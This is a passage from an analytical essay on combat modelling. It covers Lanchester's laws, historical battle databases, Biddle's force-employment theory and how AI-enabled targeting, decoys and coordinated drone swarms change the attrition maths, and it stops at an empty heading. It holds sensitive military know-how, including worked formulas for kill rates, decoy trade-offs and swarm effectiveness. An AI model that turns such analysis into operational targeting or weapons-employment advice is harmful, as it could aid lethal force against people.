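With y defenders, x − E·y stays constant, which is the linear law again. In one of Kupchan's examples, E is 1.4 and the attacker loses 5% a day. After a day, 1,400 attackers against 1,000 defenders become 1,330 against 950, and the ratio stays at 1.4:1 for as long as they fight. So the ground part of Epstein's model has an exponent of 1, although he set out to do without Lanchester. Retreat changes how fast and where the two sides fight, but it can change who wins only by giving aircraft or reinforcements more time to act.

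Epstein used his equations to argue that the United States needed five divisions for a war in the Persian Gulf, not the seven it had planned. Kupchan describes unpublished tests in which Douglas Karo found that changing some of the estimates by about 5%, which was less than their uncertainty, could reverse the winner in several of Epstein's Gulf cases.

### What the battle databases show

Helmbold and Khan had force ratios for 598 of their battles. Attackers with more than a 3:1 advantage won 78 out of 106 battles, or 74%, compared with 62% across all the battles. Attackers facing a defender 1.5 to 3 times their size still won 21 out of 45. Helmbold and Khan concluded that a 3:1 advantage was neither necessary nor sufficient for victory.

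Their data came from Dupuy's earlier research organisation, and they logged more than 400 problems while entering it into a computer. One attacker was described as withdrawing with heavy losses, but its recorded losses were 2.1%. Another was listed as both stalemated and victorious. The Army later turned the data into a database called CDB90, and the Dupuy Institute complains that the government introduced further errors when coding it.

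The Dupuy Institute maintains its own corrected and enlarged collection. The table comes from the institute's *The U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule* (2019) and covers engagements from 1904 to 1991, most of them in the Second World War. The last column leaves out limited attacks, such as probes by a single battalion of a much larger force.

| Attackers per defender | Attacker wins, all engagements (cases) | Attacker wins, without limited attacks (cases) |
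|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | 18% (11) | 20% (10) |
| 0.50–0.99 | 42% (77) | 52% (62) |
| 1.00–1.49 | 55% (150) | 62% (133) |
| 1.50–1.99 | 59% (123) | 66% (108) |
| 2.00–2.49 | 71% (56) | 80% (49) |
| 2.50–2.99 | 83% (53) | 83% (48) |
| 3.00–3.49 | 69% (48) | 70% (40) |
| 3.50–3.98 | 77% (30) | 76% (29) |
| 4.06–5.87 | 65% (66) | 73% (55) |
| 6.06–7.90 | 88% (17) | 88% (17) |
| 8.20 or more | 100% (22) | 100% (19) |

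The Army's version of the rule clearly fails here, since attackers won more than half the time at every force ratio above 1:1. Outnumbered attackers won 34 of 88 engagements (39%), and outnumbered defenders prevented an attacker win about a third of the time. If draws count as successes for the defender, always predicting that the attacker would win is right 63% of the time over the whole middle column, and always predicting that the larger side would win is right 66% of the time.

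The last column makes attackers look more successful than they were. Leaving out limited attacks removes 16 cases with an outnumbered attacker, all of which failed, judging by the percentages. Excluding probes may be reasonable, but an attack that a commander called off early can look like a probe afterwards.

The fall from 83% to 69% just above 3:1 probably means little, because there are only about 50 engagements in each group. Commanders also choose when to attack and with how many men, which distorts these figures just as it distorts loss ratios. The table therefore doesn't show how much a general would improve his chances by bringing more troops to the same battle.

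Comparing battles between the same two armies in one campaign reduces this problem. The Dupuy Institute lists 70 American attacks on German forces in Italy in 1943 and 1944. The Americans won 24 of the 56 attacks they made with less than a 2:1 advantage, and 12 of the 14 they made with more. Fourteen cases are not many, and the terrain still varied, but numbers seem to predict the winner much better when the quality of the two armies stays about the same. In the institute's engagements since 1945, by contrast, the most common attack was by a slightly smaller force, and the attacker won 75% of those 20 cases, so those attackers must have had some other advantage.

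### Dupuy's multipliers

Dupuy tried to measure such advantages. He scored each force on its numbers and firepower, then multiplied the score by factors for terrain, weather, posture, mobility and the quality of the troops. He called the result combat power, and the side with more of it should win. According to the Dupuy Institute, his research put the advantage of defending at between about 1.3 and a little over 3, depending on the ground and the time available to prepare. A hasty defence in gentle, rolling country was worth a little over 1.5.

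For example, 10,000 defenders with a factor of 1.5 for their position and 1.2 for better training have the combat power of 18,000 equally armed attackers. Dupuy didn't square troop numbers, so his method treats strength much as the linear law does. His highest values for the defence come close to the 3:1 rule, which suggests that the rule describes the strongest positions and overstates the advantage of weaker ones.

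The main objection is that an analyst can fit the factors after the battle. Dupuy calculated the relative effectiveness of two armies by comparing the actual result with the one his other factors predicted, and attributing the difference to the troops. A factor calculated this way can make the formula fit any battle. The formula is tested only when an analyst takes the factor's value from one set of battles and uses it to predict others. The Dupuy Institute has checked a later version of the model against its databases of division, battalion and company engagements, but it built both the model and the databases.

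Hindsight also affects the historians' ratings of leadership and morale, which Helmbold and Khan called "frankly judgmental". It is easy to rate a general highly once you know that he won. *Predicting Battle Outcomes with Classification Trees* (Coban, 2001) sorted battles using a series of yes-or-no questions. Force ratios and other objective measures could not explain the outcomes by themselves. The models correctly classified up to 79% of the battles set aside for testing, compared with 61% for always picking the attacker in Helmbold and Khan's data. Leadership was the most important factor until the twentieth century, when aircraft, tanks and intelligence mattered more. But some of the improvement may come from ratings that already reflect who won.

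### Biddle and the way armies use their forces

The political scientist Stephen Biddle made the most developed argument against counting either troops or weapons. In *Military Power* (2004), he divided explanations of victory into numbers, technology and force employment, or how an army uses what it has. According to the Dupuy Institute, he thought that none of the three had solid evidence behind it, and that earlier predictions based on force employment had also done poorly.

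Biddle's own theory starts from the deadliness of modern firepower. Since about 1917, troops who cross open ground in large groups have died in large numbers. Armies survive by using cover, spreading out and moving in small units while other units fire to keep the enemy under cover. They combine infantry, tanks and artillery so that each protects the others. Defenders also need depth and reserves, so that one breakthrough doesn't decide the battle. Biddle called this set of methods the modern system.

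An army that masters these methods gives the enemy little to shoot at, so extra enemy guns cause few extra losses, while an army that doesn't master them suffers more with each improvement in enemy weapons. Good force employment removes the conditions for Lanchester's square law, because most of the enemy's weapons have no visible target. Numbers still help in Biddle's theory, but how much depends on how both sides fight.

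Biddle chose campaigns in which numbers and technology would have led someone to predict the wrong result. In March 1918 the Germans broke through British lines on the Somme with almost no tanks, although machine guns and artillery were supposed to favour the defender. In Operation Goodwood in July 1944, the British had far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans but failed to break through. They sent their tanks forward in dense groups, with too little infantry, against a deep defence. His third case was the 1991 Gulf War. He argued that advanced American weapons caused such one-sided losses only because the Iraqis had prepared their positions badly. In his computer simulations of one tank battle, American losses rose sharply when the Iraqi positions were better prepared.

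The three cases are persuasive evidence against relying on numbers alone, but they don't show how often force employment decides battles. Biddle also already knew the results when he judged how well each army had fought. His statistical tests were indirect because the large databases don't record the use of cover or small-unit movement. Skill and technology are also hard to separate. Small units can operate far apart partly because they have radios, and a tank crew with thermal sights can use darkness as cover. The theory is about conventional land battles, so it has little bearing on naval combat or guerrilla war, and it doesn't explain why some armies learn these methods and others fail to.

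### What this means for AI

If Biddle is broadly right, AI may affect battles more by improving how forces fight than by making them larger. Software could help units find covered routes, coordinate their movements with supporting fire or notice that a reserve is in the wrong place. An army that adds thousands of drones without solving these problems may gain much less than its new force ratio suggests.

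AI might also make skill easier to spread. An army needs years to train good officers and loses their experience when they die, but it can copy good software to every vehicle. Every vehicle would then have the same flaws, and an enemy who found one flaw could exploit it against the whole force. There is no historical data on this, because humans made the decisions in every battle in these collections.

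Humans also decided when to stop fighting, usually well before one side was destroyed. If autonomous weapons keep fighting after losses that would make soldiers withdraw, a numerical advantage could have more time to grow.

The American attacks in Italy suggest another way this could happen. Force ratios are poor predictors of who wins across many wars partly because the armies differed so much in quality. If both sides use similar AI and it narrows the gap in skill between them, having more weapons could be a larger advantage than the historical averages imply.

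## Does AI-enabled targeting push combat toward the square law?

AI-enabled targeting pushes combat towards the square law if finding targets takes much longer than attacking them and AI shortens only the search. If AI also speeds up the attack, the search becomes the slow step again and combat moves back towards the linear law. Enemy decoys also push combat back towards the linear law. A force can therefore become many times deadlier with little change in the exponent.

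### Search time and engagement time

Lanchester's two laws describe soldiers who can see every target and soldiers who can see none, but most combat falls in between. *The Dynamics of Military Combat* (Brackney, 1959) added reconnaissance to the theory. *Lanchester-Type Models of Warfare* (Taylor, 1980) splits the time a shooter needs for each kill into the time to find a target and the time to destroy it. If a crew fires v shots an hour and each shot has a probability P of a kill, destroying a target takes 1/(v·P) hours on average. A drone crew that launches two drones an hour, each with a 50% chance of a kill, therefore needs an average of one hour to destroy a target after finding it.

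Taylor points out that the square law requires the search time to stay the same however many enemy targets there are. That is often unrealistic, because it is easier to find one tank out of fifty than the only tank in the area. Suppose a shooter needs s hours on average to find a single target. If the targets are scattered at random, the first of x targets takes about s/x hours to find. Let h be the engagement time, in hours. One shooter then needs s/x + h hours per kill, and y shooters together destroy

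y·x / (s + h·x)

targets per hour. If s is much larger than h·x, this is close to y·x/s. Losses then depend on both sides' numbers, as in unaimed fire, and the linear law follows. If h·x is much larger than s, the result is close to y/h. Only the number of shooters matters, and the square law follows.

Between these extremes, the exponent depends on how shooters divide their time between searching and engaging. In the general form, n = 1 + p − q, p is 1 here and q equals the share of time spent searching. For two similar forces, the exponent is therefore one plus the share of time spent engaging.

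With 20 targets, s = 200 and h = 1, each kill takes ten hours of searching and one hour of attacking, so the exponent is 1.09 and the linear law nearly holds. If AI scans drone video and cuts s to 5, the search takes 15 minutes, shooters spend 80% of their time attacking, and the exponent rises to 1.8. If AI then cuts h to 0.02 hours (72 seconds), shooters spend 93% of their time searching and the exponent falls to 1.07.

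To see how such a battle ends, divide the two sides' loss rates and integrate, as for Lanchester's laws. A force of x units has a strength of

s·x + h·x²/2

and the difference between the two sides' strengths stays constant. The first term comes from the linear law and the second from the square law. The table applies this to a fight to the finish between 20 units and 10, with the same s and h on both sides.

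| | Search time per kill (20 targets) | Engagement time per kill | Kills per shooter per day (20 targets) | Exponent (20 targets) | Survivors, 20 against 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow search (s = 200, h = 1) | 10 hours | 1 hour | 2.2 | 1.09 | 10.5 |
| AI speeds up the search (s = 5, h = 1) | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 19 | 1.80 | 15.6 |
| AI speeds up both (s = 5, h = 0.02) | 15 minutes | 72 seconds | 89 | 1.07 | 10.4 |

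The pure linear law would leave 10 survivors and the pure square law about 17. The second case leaves fewer than 17 because the remaining targets become harder to find as their number drops. When only five are left, finding each one takes an hour and the exponent has fallen to 1.5.

The exponent also affects how many units a commander should send. Taylor shows that committing more troops reduces the winner's losses in a square-law battle but doesn't change them in a linear-law battle. When the search is slow, sending 40 units instead of 20 against the same 10 reduces the larger side's losses from 9.5 to 8.7. With the fast search and slow attack, it reduces them from 4.4 to 2.3, so AI has made the reinforcements much more useful.

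This arithmetic assumes that no two shooters waste time on the same target, so a swarm would have to coordinate its fire. It also assumes that every unit can get into the fight. *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (2019) gives a formula in which small forces follow the square law and very large ones follow the linear law, because combat between very large forces becomes a sequence of one-on-one fights. Better search would do little to help an army whose rear units are out of range.

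### When only one side has better targeting

If the two sides have different technology, a side's strength is the enemy's search time multiplied by the side's own numbers, plus half the enemy's engagement time multiplied by the square of those numbers. So if Blue buys AI-enabled targeting, it changes the exponent on Red's numbers, not the one on its own.

Suppose 20 Blue units face Red units, and both sides start with a search time s of 200 hours and an engagement time h of 1 hour. Blue's strength is 4,200, and 20 Red units can match it. If Blue cuts its search time to 5 hours, Red needs 87 units to match the same 20 Blue ones. That is a large improvement for Blue, but the number of Red units needed rises only a little more than fourfold while search time falls fortyfold. With so many Red targets, Blue's shooters find them quickly and spend nearly all their time engaging them. If Blue also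 cuts its engagement time to 0.02 hours, Red needs about 445 units. Against a much larger enemy, fast targeting therefore helps a force far more if it can also attack quickly.

S. J. Deitchman's guerrilla model, from *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare* (1962), is an extreme case of one-sided sight, because only the guerrillas can aim. With R regulars and G guerrillas, and with g and r for their effectiveness, the losses are:

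dR/dt = −g·G

dG/dt = −r·R·G

Dividing as before leaves r·R·dR = g·dG, and integration shows that

r·R² − 2g·G

stays constant. The regulars' numbers are squared, although they are the ones who can't see, because a larger force spreads the guerrillas' aimed fire over more men. A larger guerrilla band gets no such protection, since a shell that lands at random is just as dangerous to each guerrilla as before.

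For example, suppose each guerrilla hits one regular every ten hours (g = 0.1), and each regular, firing into an area with 100 guerrillas in it, hits one every hundred hours (r = 0.0001). It then takes 447 regulars to match the 100 guerrillas. If the regulars split into two equal groups, each group can match only 25 guerrillas. The guerrillas can split up without losing strength, which is one reason small, scattered bands can wear down an army that has to guard many places.

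Deitchman concluded that guerrillas could beat a defending force that had more men and weapons overall. He thought that the defenders could win by choosing the right weapons, tactics and group sizes, but that the high ratios of regulars to guerrillas in successful campaigns would be extremely hard to reduce. *Optimization in a non-linear Lanchester-type model involving supply units* (2020) lists several later models that add intelligence about where the guerrillas are. In the example, if the regulars could direct just 10% of their fire at known guerrillas, as accurately as the guerrillas shoot at them, 252 regulars would be enough instead of 447. If they could aim all of it, they would need 100, so the first few reliable locations help the most.

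That assumes the locations are right. *The planar Lanchester model of insurgent warfare* (Aghaieebeiklavasani and Rokni Lamouki, 2025) models a war in which harm to civilians brings the insurgents new recruits. Under some conditions, the government loses because it increases its firepower. This is a mathematical result, and the authors caution that the link between civilian casualties and radicalisation needs evidence in each case. But it is a reason not to judge a targeting system only by how many targets it produces.

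### What happened when targeting sped up

Published figures suggest that AI has greatly shortened the search for some kinds of target. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, told the news site Ynet in 2023 that Israel used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza. In the 2021 war, he said, an AI system produced 100 a day, and the military attacked about half of them. The rate of producing targets therefore rose more than 700-fold, but destruction must have risen less, since half the targets were not attacked.

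In the United States, AI mainly reduced the staff needed for targeting. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps had used the Maven Smart System to match the output of the targeting staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The software combines sensor data and helps to pick targets. The reduction in staff is weak evidence about the exponent unless the corps also finds targets faster than its guns and aircraft can attack them.

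Neither figure measures accuracy, and a military can produce more targets simply by accepting weaker evidence. This shows in the time spent on human review. In 2024 *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli outlet, reported that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender had marked as a suspected militant, although the military knew that about 10% of the system's identifications were wrong. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts examined each target independently. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target can approve 180 an hour. Spending ten minutes on each would reduce that to six, and review could easily become the slowest step.

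Ukraine's armed forces have a similar problem of volume. They receive more than 600,000 reports of enemy locations a month, or about 14 a minute, according to an article in Issues in Science and Technology. Many must be repeat sightings of the same vehicle or position, but spending one minute on each report would still occupy about 42 people for eight hours every day. The reports go to both Delta, a system that maps the battlefield, and Kropyva, a targeting app. In the article's opening scene, the two systems recommend different targets from the same data without explanation, and the commander has minutes to choose.

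Better sensors alone don't remove such delays. Radar greatly helped British air defence in the Second World War, but according to NDU Press (2026), the procedures that grew up around it were just as important. They included a simple rule for plotting a fighter's course to intercept a bomber.

What limits the number of kills also determines the exponent. The table assumes that both sides face the same limit.

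| What limits the number of kills | What a side's losses depend on | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Each shooter's own search | The enemy's numbers and its own | 1 |
| Each shooter's engagement time | The enemy's numbers | 2 |
| A fixed pool of sensors that serves all shooters | Its own numbers | 0 |
| A fixed number of approvals or munitions per day | Neither side's numbers | 1 |
| No way to tell which targets are already dead | The enemy's numbers and its own | 1 |

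The first two rows apply to shooters who look for one target at a time, the case for which Taylor and Neta (2001) derive kill rates. But in an army with AI-enabled targeting, drones and satellites may search for targets and pass their locations to guns far away. If the sensors can't keep up with the guns, adding more guns doesn't produce more kills, because the extra guns have nothing to shoot at. Each side then loses a fixed percentage of its force per day, which is the logarithmic law.

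A limit on approvals or ammunition, by contrast, caps the enemy's daily losses regardless of the size of either force. This happens if headquarters can approve only 50 attacks a day, or if a factory delivers only 50 missiles a day. The cap leads to the linear law, as in Lanchester's sword fights. An army that can already find its targets may therefore gain more from another missile factory than from another artillery brigade.

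The last row concerns Fain's point that the square law requires shooters to move to a new target as soon as they have killed the previous one. If an army knows the exact positions of 20 vehicles but can't tell which it has already destroyed, half of its fire hits wrecks once ten are dead. Its kill rate falls in proportion to the number of survivors, as it does when an army shells a wood without seeing the targets inside. So software that finds targets leads to the square law only if something also checks the results of each attack.

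### Dispersal and decoys

An enemy who knows this will try to lengthen the search again, for example by spreading out. If 20 vehicles occupy twice the area, s roughly doubles. But to cancel a cut in s from 200 to 5, they would have to spread over 40 times the area, where they could hardly support each other.

Decoys may be more practical. Suppose the enemy adds 60 decoys to its 20 vehicles, the shooters can't tell them apart, and the enemy replaces each decoy that it loses. The shooters now attack four objects for every real vehicle they destroy. With D decoys, the number of kills per hour becomes

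y·x / (s + h·D + h·x)

so the time wasted on decoys, h·D, enters the formula in the same place as search time. With s = 5 and h = 1, each real kill takes four and a quarter hours instead of one and a quarter. The exponent falls from 1.8 to 1.24, most of the way back to the linear law.

The same decoys slow a shooter much less when its engagement time is 72 seconds. The time per real kill rises from 16 minutes to about 20. But the shooter uses four times as many weapons per real kill, whatever the speed of attack. Against fast autonomous weapons, decoys mainly use up ammunition, so their value depends on what a decoy costs compared with the weapon that destroys it.

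### Will AI help hiders more than finders?

Many people in the arms industry and the armed forces expect the side searching for targets to have the advantage over the side trying to hide. Christian Brose, the head of strategy at the American weapons company Anduril, predicted that hiding would become "far more difficult, if not impossible" as sensors spread, according to Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026). The same article describes how generative AI can counter this by faking text messages and voices and creating electronic signals from units that don't exist. In *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, Layton (2021) thinks machine learning finds objects in a cluttered background better and much faster than people do, but is also easy to fool.

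Researchers at RAND have argued for several years that deception could gain more. In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) reason that a force that wants to hide has complete data on its own vehicles and radio traffic, which it can use to train software that imitates them. The enemy has to work from noisy and possibly false data, with few confirmed examples of the real thing to compare with the fakes, especially if the hider adds false features to its genuine signals. Geist and Blumenthal called such automated deception planners "fog of war machines".

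*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), a RAND report co-written by Geist, develops the idea. In ScienceBlog's summary, *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, one of these machines would coordinate swarms of decoys, generate fake radio traffic and move troops while no satellite was overhead. It might also reveal some real units if that added to the confusion. Software could plan deception continuously, whereas in past wars it often depended on talented amateurs, like those who convinced Germany that the Allies would land at Calais in 1944.

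To track many targets with many sensors, a computer has to decide which detections belong to the same object, and the number of possible combinations grows extremely fast. According to ScienceBlog, the RAND report describes this problem as NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. The report concludes that no amount of computing power guarantees an answer in time to be useful.

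This is weaker support for hiding than it sounds. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and many NP-hard problems are manageable in practice. In combat modelling, for example, Slavík and Švígler prove that it is NP-hard to divide an army among several battlefields so as to cause the greatest enemy losses. But they also give a method that finds the exact best answer whenever the size of the army and the number of troops needed to win each battle are whole numbers. The amount of computation grows with the size of the army, but a modern computer can handle it.

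A finder needs only enough correct locations to keep its weapons supplied with targets, and an approximate method can provide those. The difficulty of computing an exact answer can also work against the hider, who has to choose among a huge number of possible arrangements of decoys, signals and movements, and will have to settle for an approximate plan too.

Geist and Blumenthal make a better version of the argument. Approximate methods sometimes give wrong answers, and an enemy who understands a method can arrange decoys to cause its typical errors. They report that AI systems in 2019 worked fairly well with little noise and clutter but were much less reliable in harder conditions. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the size of that drop may have changed, but enemies still have an incentive to exploit whatever errors remain.

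The strongest point is that even a superintelligent system can't use information its sensors never collected. If 60 decoys and 20 real vehicles look identical to every available sensor, the best possible analysis will be right only one time in four when it identifies an object as real. A new kind of sensor might tell them apart, for example by detecting engine heat that the decoys lack. The hider then has to build better decoys, so neither side's advantage is likely to be permanent.

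Hiding also reduces a force's own combat power. Geist and Blumenthal note that commanders have often avoided deception because it takes effort and resources away from direct attack, and that it does nothing to protect the units that the enemy does hit. A unit that stays under cover with its radio off is hard to find, but it isn't firing at the enemy. Suppose each of 20 units hides half the time, against an enemy with s = 5 and h = 1. The enemy can see ten units at any moment, enough to keep finding targets quickly, so its kill rate falls by only 17%, while the hiding force gives up half its own fire. Hiding therefore hurts the force more than it helps unless its units can disappear before the enemy's attack arrives, and faster engagement leaves them less time to do so.

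## Can a coordinated swarm get more out of its numbers?

A coordinated swarm can do more damage than the same number of drones flown separately. Dividing up the targets makes the swarm more effective than random fire, but by less than 60%. If the drones can attack repeatedly, getting all of them into the fight at once can raise the exponent on their numbers from about 1 to 2. The exponent would exceed 2 only if each drone became more effective as the swarm grew. Some simulations with perfect communication suggest this could happen, but nobody has shown it in combat.

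### What armies have fielded

*Drone Swarms* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi, describes a hundred drones that take off together and follow pre-programmed routes as a large salvo. They come much closer to being a swarm if they exchange information and divide the remaining targets among themselves after losses. Drones that follow a synchronised plan without communicating may look like a swarm from the ground, but the people who wrote the plan did all the coordinating.

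Russia has many drones but little coordination between them. It builds thousands of Shahed-type one-way attack drones a month and launches hundreds at a time, but Militarnyi found no public evidence that they reassign targets in flight. Ukraine has made more progress on coordination, though only with groups of up to about 25 drones. Militarnyi concluded in August 2026 that neither side had fielded autonomous swarms at scale.

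Even small swarms are a change from the early years of the war in Ukraine. *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), from the American think tank CNAS, described drones there as working in "stacks rather than swarms". In a stack, each drone has its own operator, and the operators coordinate with one another. The Economist's *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* (2026) dates the first combat swarm to 2021, when Israel used one in Gaza, although it is unclear how those drones communicated. The Ukrainian company Swarmer reportedly had its first success in September 2025, with one operator controlling a scout and two bombers.

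Fink and Westlake (2026) write in *NATO Drones* that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. They develop this kind of software, and they don't say how many of those missions involved drones dividing up tasks. In the system they describe, a human operator still confirms the target and decides whether to attack.

The most recent official example is a cargo service described in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), published in November. An operator marks an area on a map, and software plans routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones fly there without GPS, and the operator takes manual control for the final minutes. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. The system lets each operator handle more drones, but the drones make few decisions together. In the same month, LB.ua's *Від весільного дрона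 до рою* (2026), on a Ukrainian news site, still described swarming as the next step.

### How many shots does coordination save?

Suppose m drones attack n targets. Each drone picks a target at random and is certain to destroy it. A given target escapes one drone with probability 1 − 1/n, and escapes all of them with probability (1 − 1/n)^m. The expected number of targets destroyed is therefore

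n × (1 − (1 − 1/n)^m)

If 100 drones each pick one of 100 targets at random, they destroy about 63, because many drones hit a target that another drone has already destroyed. If software gives each drone its own target, they destroy all 100.

| Drones sent against 100 targets | Destroyed, random targets | Destroyed, assigned targets | Gain from assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22 | 25 | 13% |
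| 50 | 39 | 50 | 27% |
| 100 | 63 | 100 | 58% |
| 200 | 87 | 100 | 15% |
| 300 | 95 | 100 | 5% |

The gain from assigning targets is largest when there are as many drones as targets. A few drones rarely choose the same target, and a very large number will hit nearly everything anyway. The gain is still 58% with a thousand drones against a thousand targets, so assignment works like a higher effectiveness coefficient. Under the square law, a 58% higher coefficient is equivalent to 26% more drones. The square law already assumes that nobody wastes a shot on a dead target, so assigning targets can help a force reach an exponent of 2 but not exceed it.

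Seeing each other's results matters more if the drones sometimes miss. Suppose 200 drones attack 100 targets, and each drone has a 50% chance of destroying the target it attacks. Random fire again destroys about 63 targets, and sending two drones to each target destroys 75. If each drone can see which targets earlier drones destroyed, and attacks only those still intact, the group destroys about 97.

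Simple ways of assigning targets are older than modern AI. Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile, which entered service more than 20 years ago, can be fired in a salvo, with the first missile taking the highest-priority target, the second the next, and so on. Russia's V2U attack drones have wings of different colours to mark their order of attack. If the second drone sees the first one miss, it takes over the target. The American company Auterion says its Nemyx software also has another drone take over the target when the enemy shoots one down.

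Uncoordinated pilots can do worse than random fire. If 100 of them all attack the tank that is easiest to see, they may destroy only one, and coordination would then help far more than 58%. But some targets need several hits. InternetUA's *Як виглядає рій дронів-убивць зблизька* (2026), which retells a Bloomberg report, describes a demonstration in which an operator marked five points on a single tank. Five drones carrying chalk instead of explosives then flew the last 200 metres by themselves and hit it one after another.

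### Getting every drone into the fight

The square law assumes that every unit can fight at once, which crowded ground forces rarely manage. By Dinges's count, only about a sixth of the soldiers in Soviet combat units fought on the first day of heavy fighting at Kursk.

Drones have more room because they can approach from any side and at different heights, but they need people to operate them. According to The Economist, even a small drone can require up to six people to control and maintain it, unless it follows a pre-programmed path. An army with 100 drones and 20 pilots can fly only 20 drones at a time.

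Suppose this army's drones can attack repeatedly, and a reserve drone takes off whenever the enemy shoots one down. The enemy has equally good drones and can fly all of them at once. If the army has N drones and can fly k of them at a time, its strength under the square law is

k² + 2k × (N − k)

An army with 100 drones and 20 pilots has a strength of 3,600, the same as 60 drones that all fly together. Adding another 100 drones without more pilots would roughly double its strength, to 7,600, so the army nearly follows the linear law. But if each pilot could supervise five drones, all 100 could fly and the army's strength would be 10,000. Doubling both drones and pilots would then quadruple it. This is the clearest case of a benefit of coordination that changes the exponent.

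A Ukrainian system called Pasika shows how this might work. Its drones fly to an area and circle there, communicating by radio, until the operator picks targets for them. One National Guard operator says it has been highly effective against massed Russian assaults, which might have moved too fast for drones flown one at a time. There are no published figures to compare with this impression.

One-way attack drones gain less from arriving together, because a hundred of them can make at most a hundred attacks either way. Arriving together may still help them get past air defences.

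### Can shared information raise the exponent above 2?

Drones that share what they see might each become more effective as the swarm grows. Suppose the effectiveness of each drone is proportional to N^g, where N is the number of drones. Enemy losses are then proportional to N × N^g. In the general form of Lanchester's equations, p is 1 + g and q is 0, so the exponent is

n = 2 + g

If doubling the swarm makes each drone 10% more effective, perhaps because the drones see each target from more angles, g is about 0.14. Doubling the swarm then multiplies its strength by 4.4 instead of 4. An exponent of 3 would require each drone to become twice as effective every time the swarm doubled. Such gains couldn't continue for long, because extra sensors add nothing once the drones have located every target.

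*Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026) simulates a search by 4 to 20 underwater vehicles, some of which fail at random. A failed vehicle's data are lost unless it has already passed them to a neighbour. Covering nearly the whole area took about ten times as many vehicles when they never communicated as when they shared data whenever their paths came close.

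The benefit of sharing depended on N − 1, because a lone vehicle has no others to share with. Doubling the swarm from two vehicles to four therefore tripled its effective size, but doubling it from 10 to 20 multiplied its effective size by only 2.1, barely more than the increase in numbers.

In another of their simulations, defenders chase attackers that scatter in random directions. Software keeps assigning the nearest free defender to each attacker, starting with the attackers that have got furthest. Doubling the number of defenders cut the time to catch a large group by a factor of about 2.8, or 2^1.5, probably because in a larger group some defender is already close to each attacker. If each side in a battle destroyed the other at a rate that followed this pattern, p would be 1.5 and the exponent would be 2.5.

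This is the best evidence for an exponent above 2, but it is limited. The attackers never shot back, and every defender needed perfect information. Clark and colleagues tested only three sizes of defending force, from 24 to 48 drones, and they stress that their exponents are specific to these models.

Better planning could matter even more. With the ordinary assignment method, eight times as many attackers required about four times as many defenders, but this seemed to fall to about twice as many when a computer optimised the flight paths. Clark and colleagues call this result preliminary, and the optimisation may be too slow to use during an attack.

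### What happens when simulated swarms fight?

Clark and colleagues also simulated a two-sided battle. Between 50 and 100 attackers fly at a valuable target and steer around the 30 to 400 defenders sent to stop them. Each drone shoots at the nearest enemy.

The number of defenders needed rose in proportion to the number of attackers, which both the linear and the square law predict. Rate of fire is a better way to tell the two laws apart. If the attackers' weapons become twice as effective, the defenders need 2^(1/n) times as many drones, which is twice as many under the linear law (n = 1) and 1.4 times as many under the square law (n = 2). In the simulations, they needed about 1.5 times as many, which implies an exponent of about 1.7. These swarms were fairly close to the square law, even without assigning targets.

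Defenders could need fewer drones if those drones had longer range. By my calculation from the paper's formula, defending against 50 attackers takes about 83 drones that match the attackers' range and rate of fire, but about 99 if the defenders have only two-thirds of the range, even with twice the rate of fire.

The second kind is the better buy if it costs less than about 20% more per drone. But below a critical range, the defenders did so badly that the attackers were in effect 10 to 100 times as numerous, probably because the attackers could steer around the defenders' weapons.

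Movement also had a large effect. When 40 attackers met 40 defenders with identical weapons, the attackers destroyed all the defenders and then the target. Lanchester's equations give a draw for those numbers. The only difference between the two sides was that the attackers steered away from the defenders, while the defenders flew straight at them.

Walton, Kaminer and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control*, had a computer choose the defenders' flight paths and found that such a model can be badly misleading. Attackers in the model swerve away from defenders, and in the simplest version they swerved just as much after enemy fire had reduced a defender's chance of survival. The computer therefore blocked the attack with defenders that had almost certainly been destroyed, which Walton and colleagues call "ghost herding".

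Against 50 attackers with 10% more range than the defenders, the faulty version gave 21 as the number of defenders needed. Two corrected versions, in which attackers gradually or suddenly stop avoiding defenders that are probably dead, gave 52 and 65. When the defenders had the 10% range advantage instead, the corrected versions gave 37 and 30, while the faulty one still gave 21. The team also ran 200 simulations with random losses, in which 200 defenders faced 2,066 attackers. The corrected versions came close to the average result, but the faulty one greatly overestimated the target's chance of survival.

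In this comparison, the team varied the number of defenders and the range of the weapons but not the rate of fire, so the results don't give an exponent. They show that a small change in range can have as much effect as 15 to 35 defenders, and so can a modelling error. Clark and Kaminer worked on both studies, so the studies are not fully independent.

*Modeling drone swarms with a PDE extension of Lanchester's laws* (Randow, Allaire and colleagues, 2026), from the U.S. Military Academy at West Point, adds distance and movement to Lanchester's equations. In the model, attackers fly in a line towards a target and never shoot back. About 10% of them survived a group of defending drones that turned and chased them, while 55% survived a fixed defence with the same effectiveness, because the chasing drones had longer to shoot.

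When the defending drones have unlimited range and destroy themselves when they attack, the model reduces to the linear law. If it takes two interceptors to destroy one attacker, 100 interceptors can stop 50 attackers and 200 can stop 100. Coordination might reduce the number of interceptors needed per kill, but the exponent would still be 1.

When their weapons had a short range, some defenders never got close enough to fire. Defenders packed as tightly as the attackers did worst, because many of them trailed behind the attackers, and a group three times as wide did best. A tight formation can therefore keep drones out of the fight, much as a crowded battlefield does for soldiers. None of the three teams has calibrated its model on real combat.

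### Jamming, radio traffic and shared faults

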